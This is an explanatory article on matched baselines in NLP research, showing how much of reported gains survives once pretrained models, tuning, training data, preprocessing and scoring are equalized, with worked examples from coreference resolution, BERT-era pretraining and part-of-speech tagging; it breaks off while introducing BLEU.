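# Matched baselines in natural-language processing: how reported gains are checked and how much of them survives

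## What a reported gain is and what a matched baseline controls for

Natural-language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, including translation, summarization and question answering. Researchers measure progress mostly by scoring a new method on a standard test and comparing the result with the score of an existing method, the baseline. The difference between the two scores is the reported gain. It often has several causes, because the two systems tend to differ in more than the method. The newer one may use a larger model, or its developers may have had more training text and spent longer adjusting it. Any such difference that could explain the gap is a confound. To remove confounds, researchers build a matched baseline by rerunning the existing method with the same resources and conditions as the new one, apart from the change they want to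 test. The gain that remains over the matched baseline is the surviving gain.

### Building and scoring a system

In coreference resolution, for example, the task is to decide which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. A developer usually starts with a pretrained model, a neural network already trained on a very large amount of text. The developer adds a task-specific component, which here estimates how likely two expressions are to refer to the same thing, and then trains the model on documents in which people have marked the right answers. This training adjusts the network's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers the model learns.

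The developer has to choose other settings before training, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights. The starting values of the new weights and the order of the training documents are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and a run with a different seed usually gives a slightly different score. The training recipe is the full set of choices about data, schedule, length of training and so on. Many recent systems skip task training and instead instruct a large pretrained model in words, in which case the wording of the instruction plays much the same role as a hyperparameter.

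Scoring a system requires separate collections of data. The system learns from the training set, and the developer compares settings on the validation set and keeps the best. The test set should stay untouched until the end, because choosing settings by their test score inflates that score. A metric, such as the percentage of correct answers, turns the system's outputs into a score. *Are We Learning Yet* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that researchers treat as an indicator of progress on some broader task. For example, researchers use a score on one collection of annotated news articles to indicate progress on coreference in general.

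### From two scores to a claim

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card and colleagues identified claims of improvement by two signs, a bold number for the new model in the results table and an announcement of a state-of-the-art result in the text. They found 57 such claims in 14 papers with scores on GLUE, a collection of English-understanding tests, and measured each improvement from the best previous score. Researchers can make this kind of claim without running the older system again.

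Researchers often copy a competing system's score from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the system. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, reviewed 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020. Papers rarely copied scores before 2015, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. Copying saves the time and cost of rebuilding the older system, but its score then reflects the data and tuning used in the earlier work. In the same two years, 38.5% of papers declared a method superior although the systems they compared had used different data. Marie and colleagues raise the standard objection from experimental science that an experiment that changes the data and the algorithm together cannot show which of them changed the score.

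The score that authors copy for an older method, or get from a quick run of it, may also fall well short of what the method can do. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that in graph machine learning, which deals with networks of linked items instead of text, 67.1% of the papers examined gave at least one method a result significantly worse than another paper had already recorded for it.

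### Splitting the gain in two

The matched baseline divides a reported gain into two parts:

reported gain = (new score − matched baseline) + (matched baseline − published baseline)

The first bracket is the surviving gain, and the second is how much the old method improves under the new method's conditions.

In an invented example, a paper copies a published baseline score of 70 and reports 74 for its new method, a gain of 4 points. Someone then retrains the old method on the pretrained model that the new one used, with the same data and tuning effort, and it scores 73. One point of the gain survives, because the old method gets the other 3 under matched conditions.

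The matched baseline cancels out of the sum, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are, and the evidence depends entirely on how the 73 was obtained. If someone retrains the old method carelessly and gets 69, the equation gives a surviving gain of 5, more than the paper reported. A retrained score below the published one may be legitimate, since the original run may have been lucky or its scoring lenient, but it needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

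*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* expresses the second bracket as a fraction. Take the distance between a method's score in some paper and the best result known for the dataset, and ask how much of that distance disappears when a better recorded score for the same method replaces the paper's own:

|paper's score − recorded score| / |paper's score − best known result|

With the invented figures and a best known result of 74, this fraction is 3/4. In practice it is probably a little too high, because the best of several recorded scores is partly due to luck.

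When the reported difference is a ratio, the parts multiply. An earlier study had concluded that diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes, need about 16 times the training computation of ordinary left-to-right models to predict text equally well. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained about 1,700 models at matched computation and got 17.8 times with the older way of scoring. That method used the left-to-right models' exact prediction error but only an upper bound on the diffusion models' error, averaged over random word orders that they never use in practice. Scoring the same trained models by their exact error, in the order they really use, lowered the ratio to 12.8, so the change in scoring accounted for a factor of about 1.4. Newer designs that work through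 text in blocks lowered it to 7.8 with blocks of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 3.0 with blocks of 4.

Only the step from 17.8 to 12.8 removes a confound. The later steps change the diffusion model itself, so they show how much more efficient current designs are. Wang and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap to the scoring artifact. That is fair by subtraction, but removing the artifact reduces the 17.8-fold gap by a factor of only about 1.4.

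### How the split depends on the setting

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers test an old and a new method on both an old and a new pretrained model.

| | Old pretrained model | New pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 70 | 75 |
| New method | 72 | 75.5 |

A paper that applies a new method to a new pretrained model and copies the old model's score as its baseline will report a gain of 5.5 points. Researchers who match the baseline on the new model will credit the method with 0.5 points and the model with 5. If they match on the old model, the method gets 2 and the model 3.5. Both splits are correct. They differ because the method and the better model correct some of the same errors, worth 1.5 points here, and whichever is added second gets no credit for those. Averaging the two values for the method gives 1.25 points, which is not its gain on either model. A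 developer who has the new model should care about the 0.5, while someone asking what the method contributed when it first appeared might reasonably prefer the 2.

Denkowski and Neubig (2017), in *Stronger Baselines for Trustable Results in Neural Machine Translation*, tested published translation techniques on plain and stronger systems and found that the conclusions could change with the baseline. Liao and colleagues describe a case from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, where researchers tested all four combinations of two algorithms with and without a set of refinements. The algorithm PPO came with several implementation refinements that its predecessor TRPO lacked, such as the scaling and clipping of rewards. PPO beat TRPO when both had the refinements and when neither did, so part of its gain came from the algorithm. But the refinements improved results more than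 the change of algorithm did, so TRPO with them beat PPO without them.

There can also be more than one defensible baseline. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, and researchers measure its benefit against a direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, point out that in 16 of 20 published comparisons nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the "direct" condition too. They tested one baseline that only requested a direct answer and another that forced one, by writing the opening of the answer for the model and cutting it off after at most 16 more tokens. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought prompting improved a commercial model with its reasoning mode switched off by 2.7 points over the requested answers and 16.0 over the forced ones.

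Most of the discrepancy arises because the model still wrote at length on 79% of the questions when asked for the answer alone, so the baseline already included much of the benefit. If only the other 21% of questions had anything left to gain, the expected gain would be 16.0 × 0.21, or about 3.4 points, which is close to the 2.7. Across 29 open-weight models, switching baselines reversed which model gained more in about one pair in five. Both baselines are valid. The forced-answer baseline shows how much written reasoning adds over no reasoning, while the requested-answer baseline is closer to showing what a user gains by asking for reasoning.

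### Kinds of confound

Liao and colleagues drew on 107 surveys of evaluation problems in language, vision, recommender systems and other fields, and sorted the failures into internal and external ones. Internal failures make the comparison on a single benchmark unreliable. The first is variation between implementations. Among three public versions of TRPO, the best earned an average reward of nearly 2,000 on a standard control task, while another earned 500. The second is error in the test set, such as wrong labels or test items that also occur in the training data. The third is repeated use of the same test set, although the studies they cite found surprisingly little harm from it. The fourth is an inadequate baseline, typically a simple method that nobody tuned carefully.

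Throughout the surveys, researchers had compared methods with unequal pretrained models and unequal tuning. In metric learning, where a system learns to judge how similar two items are, researchers who equalized both found that the best methods differed only marginally, if at all.

A matched baseline controls for differences in implementation, pretrained model and tuning. It does less about a flawed test set, which usually affects both systems alike. The exception is when the newer pretrained model saw the test questions during training and the older one did not. This is a confound, and a matched baseline can control for it by using the same pretrained model in both systems. A matched baseline can't correct for a metric or dataset that represents the task poorly, so a gain can survive every control and still have no practical value.

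Researchers can also run an ablation, removing or reverting one component of the new system to see what it contributed. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt complained that papers often propose several changes at once without the ablations that would show which of them mattered. An ablation does not replace a matched baseline, because it can show that a component helps the new system without showing whether the old method would have done as well with equal care.

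### What researchers can hold equal

"The same resources" has several meanings, and each leaves something free to differ.

| Quantity held equal | Question it helps answer | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Which method does best in a given amount of storage? | Arithmetic and speed |
| Arithmetic operations | Which does best for a given amount of computation? | Parameters, tokens seen, speed on real hardware |
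| Running time | Which does best on a given machine in a given time? | Quality of the code, suitability of the hardware |
| Training tokens | Which learns more from the same text? | Computation spent on each token |
| Tuning trials | Which does best after an equally long search? | Cost of a trial, suitability of the settings tried |
| Information available | Does the technique help, apart from any extra knowledge? | How well each system can use the information |

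No comparison can equalize all of these, because a model's design ties some of them together. Looped Transformers are a clear example. A Transformer, the standard architecture of current language models, passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A looped Transformer passes it through the same layers repeatedly. If a plain model uses each weight once per token, a looped model with the same number of weights that runs through its layers twice does about twice as much arithmetic. To do the same arithmetic as the plain model, it must have about half as many weights. Whenever the layers run more than once, the two models cannot match in both weights and arithmetic.

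The choice of what to match affects which model comes out ahead. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on mathematical word problems in which all the models had trained on the same 250 billion tokens. Each of the four looped models beat the plain model with the same number of distinct layers. Compared with a plain model that made the same 24 layer passes, the looped models with 12, 8, 6 and 4 distinct layers differed by +5.0, −0.9, +0.5 and −4.5 points. The 12-layer looped model, despite its 5-point lead, had a worse perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), at 7.90 against 7.40. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) also reports that the best design depends on whether storage, training computation or efficiency in use is the limit.

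Matching can also put one side at a disadvantage. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) cite a comparison at equal arithmetic in which researchers had shrunk the baseline, the pretrained model BERT, to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while the proposed model had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Matching on parameters instead penalizes mixture-of-experts models, which store many weights but use only a few for each token. Dehghani and colleagues advise researchers to find the best match they can and to show several alternatives.

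Sometimes a difference between the models is part of the method. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used the same data, training steps and hardware for both models but left the diffusion model with 31.6% more parameters, because cutting it down would have compromised its design. The extra parameters should have helped the diffusion model, but it still learned more slowly, so the mismatch does little to weaken the conclusion here.

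When researchers can vary a quantity freely, comparing systems at a single matched value may still mislead, so it is better to plot results across a range of values. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues proposed accounting for tuning effort by reporting the expected validation score at each computation budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same for computation at answer time, since newer models often outperform older ones only at larger budgets.

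Unlike the other items on the list, information has no natural unit. In 2005 the NLP researcher Hal Daumé gave a talk at MIT about a summarization system called BayeSum, and Regina Barzilay asked whether any of the baselines had access to the same information as the proposed system. None did, and Daumé fixed this by the time the paper came out. A single score doesn't show whether a gain comes from a new source of knowledge or a new technique. Daumé had meant to show that his technique was useful, but a listener could just as well have attributed the improvement to the extra data.

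The effects of a new technique and new data cannot always be separated, because the data are sometimes usable only with the technique, and then the finding is about the combination. Daumé argued in 2014 that researchers should still separate them as far as possible, but admitted that few want to publish a result in which the data bring 90% of the gain and the technique 10%. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialized models for data such as tables, graphs and proteins, and met the same problem. Where direct tests existed, Rezaee traced the apparent parity between the two kinds of model to unequal information, contaminated benchmarks, or computation outside the language model.

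## A worked example: five years of coreference resolution measured again

Coreference resolution, the task of grouping expressions that refer to the same thing, is a good first case because its newer systems nearly always used newer pretrained models. In *A Controlled Reevaluation of Coreference Resolution Models*, Porada, Zou and Cheung (2024) asked how much of the recent progress came from the pretrained models and how much from the designs on top of them. They rebuilt five systems whose reported accuracy was state of the art when they came out, and removed the differences between them step by step.

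### The task and the five systems

In the sentence "Anna lent her brother the car because he had missed his train", a coreference system should put "Anna" and "her" in one group and "her brother", "he" and "his" in another. Each of these expressions is called a mention. Researchers usually train and test on the English part of OntoNotes, a collection of news, magazine articles, blogs and conversations in which annotators marked such groups. The standard split has 1,940 documents for training, 343 for validation and 348 for testing.

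The usual score, CoNLL F1, runs from 0 to 100 and averages three measures, which count links between mentions, single mentions and whole groups. Each measure combines precision (how much of the system's output is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the system found). If a text mentions Anna three times and a system groups only two of the mentions, it has found one of the two links needed to join all three, so its recall on the link measure is 50%. The average became standard after a 2012 competition adopted it. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, a doctoral thesis that returns to the same experiments, Porada (2025) points out that the average has no empirical justification.

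C2F (coarse-to-fine, 2018) is the oldest of the five systems. It uses a pretrained model to turn each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers. A smaller network on top, the task-specific head, scores stretches of text as possible mentions, discards the unlikely ones and compares each remaining mention with earlier ones. S2E (2021) changes this design to save memory, representing each stretch of text by its first and last tokens alone. WLC (2021) saves time by linking single words and working out the full expressions afterwards. LingMess (2023) extends S2E with separate scorers for different kinds of pair, such as a pronoun and a name.

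The fifth system, Link-Append, reads a document one sentence at a time and writes out, as text, which mentions in the new sentence belong with which earlier ones. Bohnet, Alberti and Collins (2022) introduced it in *Coreference Resolution through a seq2seq Transition-Based System*, where they also remarked that several record-setting systems had kept essentially the same design and swapped in stronger pretrained models. The score for that shared design rose from 67.2 in 2017 to 73.0 with ELMo, 76.9 with BERT and 79.6 with SpanBERT. ELMo and some feature tuning accounted for 5.1 of the 5.8 points gained in the first step, and a new inference method for only 0.7.

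### Removing the differences

Porada and colleagues first rewrote all five systems in one software library, kept each one's original settings and compared the results with the published test scores. The largest discrepancy was 0.2 points. This step guards against a carelessly rebuilt baseline. They lacked the resources to train Link-Append at its full 13 billion parameters, so they ran the weights that its developers had released. The result matched the published score of 83.3, which confirms their data processing and scoring but does not test their training code for that system.

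Next they gave the four other systems the same pretrained model, DeBERTa, which none of the published versions had used. The 2019 version of C2F, which set the 76.9 record, had trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training documents) and LingMess for 129. Porada and colleagues tried 25, 50 and 125 epochs for every system. For the four DeBERTa systems they also tried four head sizes, from 1,024 to 4,096 units, a range that covers every size in the earlier work. C2F's developers had cut each training document to a few sentences to save memory. Porada and colleagues instead trained it on as much of each document as would fit in memory.

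| System | Published pretrained model | Published (test) | Rebuilt (test) | On DeBERTa-large (validation) | After equal search as well (validation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2F | BERT-large | 76.9 | 77.1 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
| S2E | Longformer-large | 80.3 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| WLC | RoBERTa-large | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| LingMess | Longformer-large | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Link-Append | mT5-XXL | 83.3 | 83.3 | – | – |

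Changing the pretrained model raised C2F's score by 3.7 points and the other three systems' scores by at most 0.3, as those systems already used stronger models. Porada and colleagues put the remaining spread at less than one point. That is true of the gap between the oldest and newest systems (0.9), but S2E trails LingMess by 1.2. The equal search and longer input added another 0.4 to C2F, but the scores do not show how much of that came from more epochs, a bigger head or more text.

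### What is left of the gain

LingMess led C2F by 4.5 points in the published test scores but by 0.5 under controlled conditions, so about a ninth of the reported gain survived. C2F improved by 4.3 points under the controlled conditions. That improvement and the remaining 0.5-point lead add up to 4.8 points, more than the reported 4.5, because LingMess also improved by 0.3.

The starting figure of 4.5 is also generous. C2F had already reached 79.6 with SpanBERT in 2020, which puts LingMess's lead at 1.8 points. Part of the correction was therefore available from published results, without new experiments.

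The published gap comes from the test set and the controlled gap from the validation set. This difference matters for the half point that remained, though little for the 4 points that disappeared. According to Bohnet and colleagues, C2F on SpanBERT scores 0.5 higher on validation than on test, while Link-Append scores 0.1 lower. With shifts that different, a gap of 0.5 on one set could plausibly disappear or double on the other. Porada and colleagues released the controlled systems' test scores with their code but left them out of the paper.

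The researchers ran a significance test on the validation scores. A permutation test randomly swaps the outputs of two systems, here 10,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled outputs differ by as much as the real ones did. At a threshold of 0.1, LingMess differed significantly from every other system, while C2F and WLC did not differ significantly from each other. The threshold is lenient because one in ten comparisons between equally good systems would pass it by chance, and four systems make six comparisons. The test also accounts only for chance in which documents are in the validation set. Retraining with a new seed might change either score, so the half-point difference is probably real for these trained models, but it is less certain that the LingMess design causes it.

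### How much depends on the shared pretrained model

The surviving gain also depends on the size of DeBERTa. On the base version, which has 138 million parameters instead of 405 million, the four systems scored 77.3, 78.6, 79.1 and 79.5, from oldest to newest. The newest led the oldest by 2.2 points, compared with 0.9 on the large version with the same original settings. The newer designs may make up for weaknesses that a bigger pretrained model doesn't have. But the base-size comparison kept C2F's short training and truncated documents, which may also help explain the wider gap.

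Martinelli, Barba and Navigli (2024) report that their system, Maverick, reached 83.6 on the OntoNotes test set, 2.2 points above LingMess, but Maverick used DeBERTa and LingMess had used Longformer. They therefore compared the two systems with matched pretrained models. Maverick won by 2.8 points on DeBERTa-base (81.4 against 78.6) and lost by 0.4 on Longformer-large (81.0 against 81.4). They conclude that their training procedure makes better use of DeBERTa. That may well be right, in which case the gain comes from combining the two, and a comparison on only one of the pretrained models would have been misleading.

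Martinelli and colleagues could not run the older systems with DeBERTa-large, the version behind their best score, because those systems did not fit on their one graphics card. Porada and colleagues had trained LingMess with that size of model and got 81.7, which would leave a gain of about 1.9 points. But Porada's score comes from the validation set, and Martinelli's team used a later version of DeBERTa. The two teams also got different scores for LingMess with DeBERTa-base, 79.5 and 78.6. That difference of 0.9 points on nearly the same baseline is larger than the half point by which LingMess beat C2F.

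### Other texts and other measures

Porada and colleagues then tested the systems, without further training, on two other datasets. OntoGUM contains 213 documents from a wider range of genres, with annotations that its makers converted to the OntoNotes rules. GAP has 2,000 passages from Wikipedia, each with a pronoun and two people or things it might refer to.

| System (DeBERTa-large, after equal search) | OntoNotes | OntoGUM | GAP |
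|---|---|---|---|
| C2F | 81.2 | 66.9 | 78.1 |
| S2E | 80.5 | 65.9 | 79.9 |
| WLC | 81.1 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| LingMess | 81.7 | 66.4 | 79.4 |

All four systems scored about 15 points lower on OntoGUM than on OntoNotes. C2F came first on OntoGUM, half a point ahead of LingMess, and this lead passed the same significance test as LingMess's lead on OntoNotes. Porada and colleagues conclude that C2F, the oldest system, generalizes best to other genres, but the evidence is narrow. C2F came last on GAP, and with DeBERTa-base it came last on OntoGUM as well. The search that raised its OntoNotes score by 0.4 coincided with a drop on GAP from 79.1 to 78.1.

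The thesis keeps all of these numbers and interprets them using measurement theory. Researchers read an OntoNotes score as evidence about a coreference design, but the score also changes with the pretrained model. Porada classes this as a failure of discriminant validity, meaning that the measure responds to something it was not supposed to measure. The change in ranking between datasets is a separate failure of convergent validity, because two measures of the same ability should agree.

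Some of the later designs' advantages did survive, but in memory and speed rather than accuracy. S2E needed 2.7 gigabytes of memory and 45 milliseconds per document, compared with 8.7 gigabytes and 129 milliseconds for C2F. Its developers had wanted to save memory without losing accuracy, and in the controlled comparison it lost 0.7 points. WLC was not the best choice for any trade-off between accuracy, speed and memory.

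### Encoders against decoders

The four systems on DeBERTa are encoder systems, since their pretrained model only turns text into vectors. Link-Append needs a model that can also write text, so Porada and colleagues call it a decoder-based system. It cannot run on DeBERTa, so they matched the size of the pretrained models instead. LingMess scored 81.7 with 561 million parameters, while Link-Append scored 66.2 with 582 million and 66.5 with 1.23 billion. Link-Append took about 52 seconds per document, compared with 0.08 for LingMess. With a DeBERTa of 1.5 billion parameters, LingMess scored 82.5 on the test set, the same as ASP, another text-generating system, with 11 billion. They concluded that encoder systems beat decoder systems of comparable size at every scale they tested.

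However, pretrained models of the same size can give scores about a point apart, even with the same method. Zhang, Wiseman and Stratos (2023), in *Seq2seq is All You Need for Coreference Resolution*, trained an ordinary text-to-text model to copy out a document with the mentions tagged by group. They applied this method to three pretrained models of 3 billion parameters each. The original T5 scored 81.6, and two versions of it trained further on many language tasks scored 82.5 and 82.6.

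Link-Append is also a poor representative of decoder systems at small sizes. Bohnet and colleagues found that its validation score fell from 83.2 on the largest mT5 model to 78.0 on the next one down, and speculated that the ability emerges only with scale. They published nothing on smaller models, so the scores around 66 come from training code that no published result could confirm, although Bohnet did help with the rebuilding. Other systems of this kind hold up much better:

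| System | Pretrained model | Parameters | OntoNotes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess (encoder) | DeBERTa-large | 561 million | 81.7 (validation) |
| Link-Append | mT5-base | 582 million | 66.2 (validation) |
| Tagged copying | T5-large | 770 million | 77.2 (validation) |
| ASP | FLAN-T5-large | 770 million | 80.2 (test) |
| LingMess (encoder) | DeBERTa | 1.5 billion | 82.5 (test) |
| ASP | T0 | 3 billion | 82.3 (test) |
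| Tagged copying | T0 | 3 billion | 82.9 (test) |
| ASP | FLAN-T5-XXL | 11 billion | 82.5 (test) |
| Link-Append | mT5-XXL | 13 billion | 83.3 (test) |

At the small end, LingMess leads Link-Append by 15 points but leads the somewhat larger ASP by only about 1.5. At the large end, LingMess matches an ASP model seven times its size. But ASP gained just 0.2 points between 3 and 11 billion parameters, so LingMess matches an ASP model twice its size almost as well. Tagged copying at 3 billion parameters beats both LingMess and ASP. Below 1.5 billion parameters, the encoder systems are still more accurate at a given size, and they are far faster than Link-Append. How their accuracy compares above that size is unknown, because nobody in this comparison trained a larger encoder.

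Decoder systems can at least be compared on the same pretrained model, and Zhang and colleagues did this with an older system, TANL. Its published score, on a small T5 model, was 72.8, which is 10.1 points below the 82.9 of their own method, tagged copying. When they rebuilt TANL on the same 3-billion-parameter T0 and doubled its input length to match theirs, it scored 79.6. This reduced the new method's gain to 3.3 points, with the bigger pretrained model and longer input accounting for the other 6.8.

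The same confound now appears with larger models. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2025) describes a competition among nine systems, four of them in a track for large language models such as Llama-3.1-8B. The systems ranged from 54 million to 12 billion trainable parameters, so their ranking reflects differences in the underlying models as well as in the methods.

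## Matching training data, preprocessing and scoring

Papers normally name the pretrained model a system uses, so readers can spot a change of model in the results table. Readers are much less likely to notice that two systems were trained on different text, that one team cleaned its text more thoroughly, or that two scoring programs split words differently, because authors often omit these details. Any of these differences can change a score by more than a typical new method does.

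Researchers can find these differences by changing one stage of the work and keeping the others fixed. Scoring takes the least computation to check, because they can score one system's finished output in several ways, and any difference in the results must come from the scoring. Checking the preprocessing (the cleaning and reformatting of text before a system uses it) usually means retraining the same method on text prepared differently. Checking the training data takes the most computation, because it can mean pretraining a whole model again.

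### Training data and length of training

Google's BERT learned by masked language modeling, in which the training program hides 15% of the tokens in a text and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. XLNet, a 2019 successor, used a different objective and beat BERT on standard tests, but its developers also used nearly ten times as much text and four times as many training sequences.

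In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture and masked objective but improved the training recipe. They masked different tokens each time a text was repeated, dropped BERT's second objective of predicting whether one passage comes after another, and used larger batches. They then added more text, and finally trained for longer. In the table, MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows logically from another, and SQuAD 2.0 tests question answering, with some questions that have no answer. The sequence counts are batch size times training steps.

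| Model (large version) | Training text | Sequences processed | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Books and Wikipedia | 0.3 billion | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| XLNet | Books and Wikipedia | 0.3 billion | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa | Books and Wikipedia | 0.8 billion | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| XLNet | 126 GB | 1.0 billion | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 2.5 billion | 90.0 | 88.7 |
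| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 4.1 billion | 90.2 | 89.4 |

The final RoBERTa averaged 88.5 on the GLUE leaderboard, against 88.4 for XLNet. On RACE, a reading test taken from English exams in China, it scored 83.2, against 81.7 for XLNet and 72.0 for BERT. Of the 3.6 points it gained over BERT on MNLI, 2.4 came with the same books and Wikipedia text that BERT used, 0.3 from ten times as much text and 0.9 from training five times as long. Liu and colleagues present the 2.4 points as the gain when they control for training data. The text was the same, but that run processed about three times as many sequences as BERT's did, and BERT spent the first 90% of its training on shorter sequences. The 2.4 points therefore combine the effects of a better training procedure and more training.

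XLNet's design still seems to have improved scores. The smaller versions of the models are more closely matched, because they all trained on books and Wikipedia for a million steps of 256 sequences. On SQuAD 2.0, the published scores were 76.3 for BERT and 81.3 for XLNet, a gain of 5.0 points. The retrained BERT scored 79.1 or 79.7, depending on how Liu and colleagues packed sentences into sequences, so about 2 points of the gain survived. On MNLI, 1.1 of the 1.5 points survived. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rival methods might improve with more tuning. Their results show that BERT's design could reach XLNet's scores with enough training, and the final RoBERTa had processed four times as many sequences as XLNet.

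### Several changes at once

Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023), in *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP*, argue that this kind of confusion is normal in pretraining research, where a new model often combines a new objective with more text, more parameters and the latest hyperparameters. They compare this to a drug trial in which patients take drug A ten times a day and drug B twice a day. If A does better, nobody knows whether the drug or the dose was responsible. Their term "scientific debt" adapts "technical debt", the rework that programmers create for themselves when they release quick solutions.

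Nityasya and colleagues tested BERT's lead over two earlier models, ELMo and GPT-1. ELMo used two LSTMs, an older type of network, one reading left to right and the other right to left. Its users took its output as fixed features instead of training the whole model on their task. GPT-1 was a Transformer trained whole on each task, but it read only left to right and had learned from less text than BERT. The researchers retrained all three on BERT's data with the same 110-million-parameter Transformer, trained the whole model on each task, and ran 42 combinations of settings and seeds per model and task.

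| Average GLUE test score | Published | Retrained, 1 million steps | Retrained, 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| ELMo | 70.3 | 76.8 | – |
| GPT-1 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Left-to-right and right-to-left models combined | – | 76.3 | 75.9 |

BERT's published lead over ELMo was 8.8 points, and 1.2 points remained in the matched comparison. ELMo's improvement accounts for 6.5 points of the 7.6-point reduction. The other 1.1 points came from the retrained BERT scoring below its published result, mostly on one of the eight tasks.

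The matching has limits. The retrained ELMo keeps little of the original except the idea of combining two networks that read in opposite directions. Each network is the size of BERT, so BERT kept its lead with half the weights. Nityasya and colleagues write in their abstract that the older methods can match or beat BERT, but the one clear win is for the combined pair at 200,000 steps, which had twice the weights and twice the training.

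In the shorter runs, BERT's lead over the left-to-right model shrank from 2.6 points to 0.5. Nityasya and colleagues suggest that a left-to-right model learns faster because it predicts every token in a batch, while BERT predicts only about 15% of them.

They ask for standard public training collections in several sizes. Developers could still train on private text, but would also release a version trained on a standard collection. They also ask authors to separate a model's main novelty from its engineering improvements, give the baselines any improvements that would help them too, tune the new model and the baselines equally, and run more ablations. Their own comparison used as much compute as training ten BERTs, so they want reviewers to reward such work even when it is imperfect.

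Later comparisons came much closer to this standard. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models of up to a billion parameters on the same text in the same order. Masked training generally gave better results by the end, but left-to-right training was ahead on sentence classification and question answering for about the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps, which fits the pattern in the shorter BERT runs. A comparison at a single training length could therefore favor either method. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained matched pairs on up to 2 trillion tokens and released the text in training order. The models in each pair differ only in their training objective and in whether they have access to later words. Masked models did better at classification and search, and left-to-right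 models at generating text.

Matching the data can also reverse a gain. ModernBERT's developers reported that the 2024 encoder beat DeBERTaV3 on several tests, but they did not release its training text. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) trained ModernBERT on the same French text as an existing French DeBERTaV3. ModernBERT trailed on all five tasks, by 0.3 to 1.7 points, although it had made more than three passes through the text and DeBERTaV3 only one. Its advantage was speed, as it needed 1,300 GPU-hours against DeBERTaV3's 2,700, partly because of engineering that DeBERTaV3 did not yet have. Training data is therefore a likely explanation for the English gain, but the experiment does not prove it, because it was in French and kept ModernBERT's original pretraining settings.

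### Preprocessing: the dictionary behind the taggers

Even copies of the same training text can differ. BERT's books and Wikipedia came to 16 GB in Liu and colleagues' copy and 13 GB in the XLNet developers' copy, probably because the two teams had cleaned Wikipedia differently. Cleaning can matter a lot, as older work on unsupervised part-of-speech tagging shows. These taggers learn to label each word as a noun, verb and so on from unlabeled text and a dictionary of each word's possible labels. Published accuracies ranged from 87% to 96%, but the studies used different texts, test sets and label sets.

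Banko and Moore (2004), in *Part of Speech Tagging in Context*, rebuilt the main taggers and compared them on the same text with the same dictionary, which they extracted from the hand-labeled Penn Treebank. To their surprise, accuracy was only 71.9% to 77.2%, far below the published figures. The dictionary contained many rare or mistaken labels. For instance, annotators had sometimes marked "a" as a symbol and had labeled every word in a title as a proper noun. The taggers initially treated each label listed for a word as equally likely, so one annotation error could mislead them about a very common word.

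Banko and Moore later learned from Eric Brill, who had developed one of the taggers, that earlier versions of it had used a restricted dictionary, which the published reports had not stated explicitly. When Banko and Moore removed each word's rare labels from the dictionary, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points, depending on the tagger, to between 93.9% and 95.9%. The gap between the best and worst taggers narrowed from 5.3 points to 2.0.

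The gain from Banko and Moore's new tagger also depended on the dictionary. The tagger used the labels on both sides of a word, and it beat the standard design by 5.0 points with the raw dictionary but by only 0.1 with the clean one. Cleaning also gave the taggers extra information, because Banko and Moore identified rare labels by counting them in hand-labeled text, which unsupervised taggers are supposed to do without. They acknowledged this and worked on training methods that cope better with a noisy dictionary.

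### Scoring: how BLEU depends on tokenization

Translation researchers have mostly measured quality with BLEU, which compares a system's output with a human reference translation:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. BP is a penalty for output that is too short. As *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains, BLEU also limits how often a repeated phrase can count, so that a system can't raise its score by repeating phrases that are likely to match.

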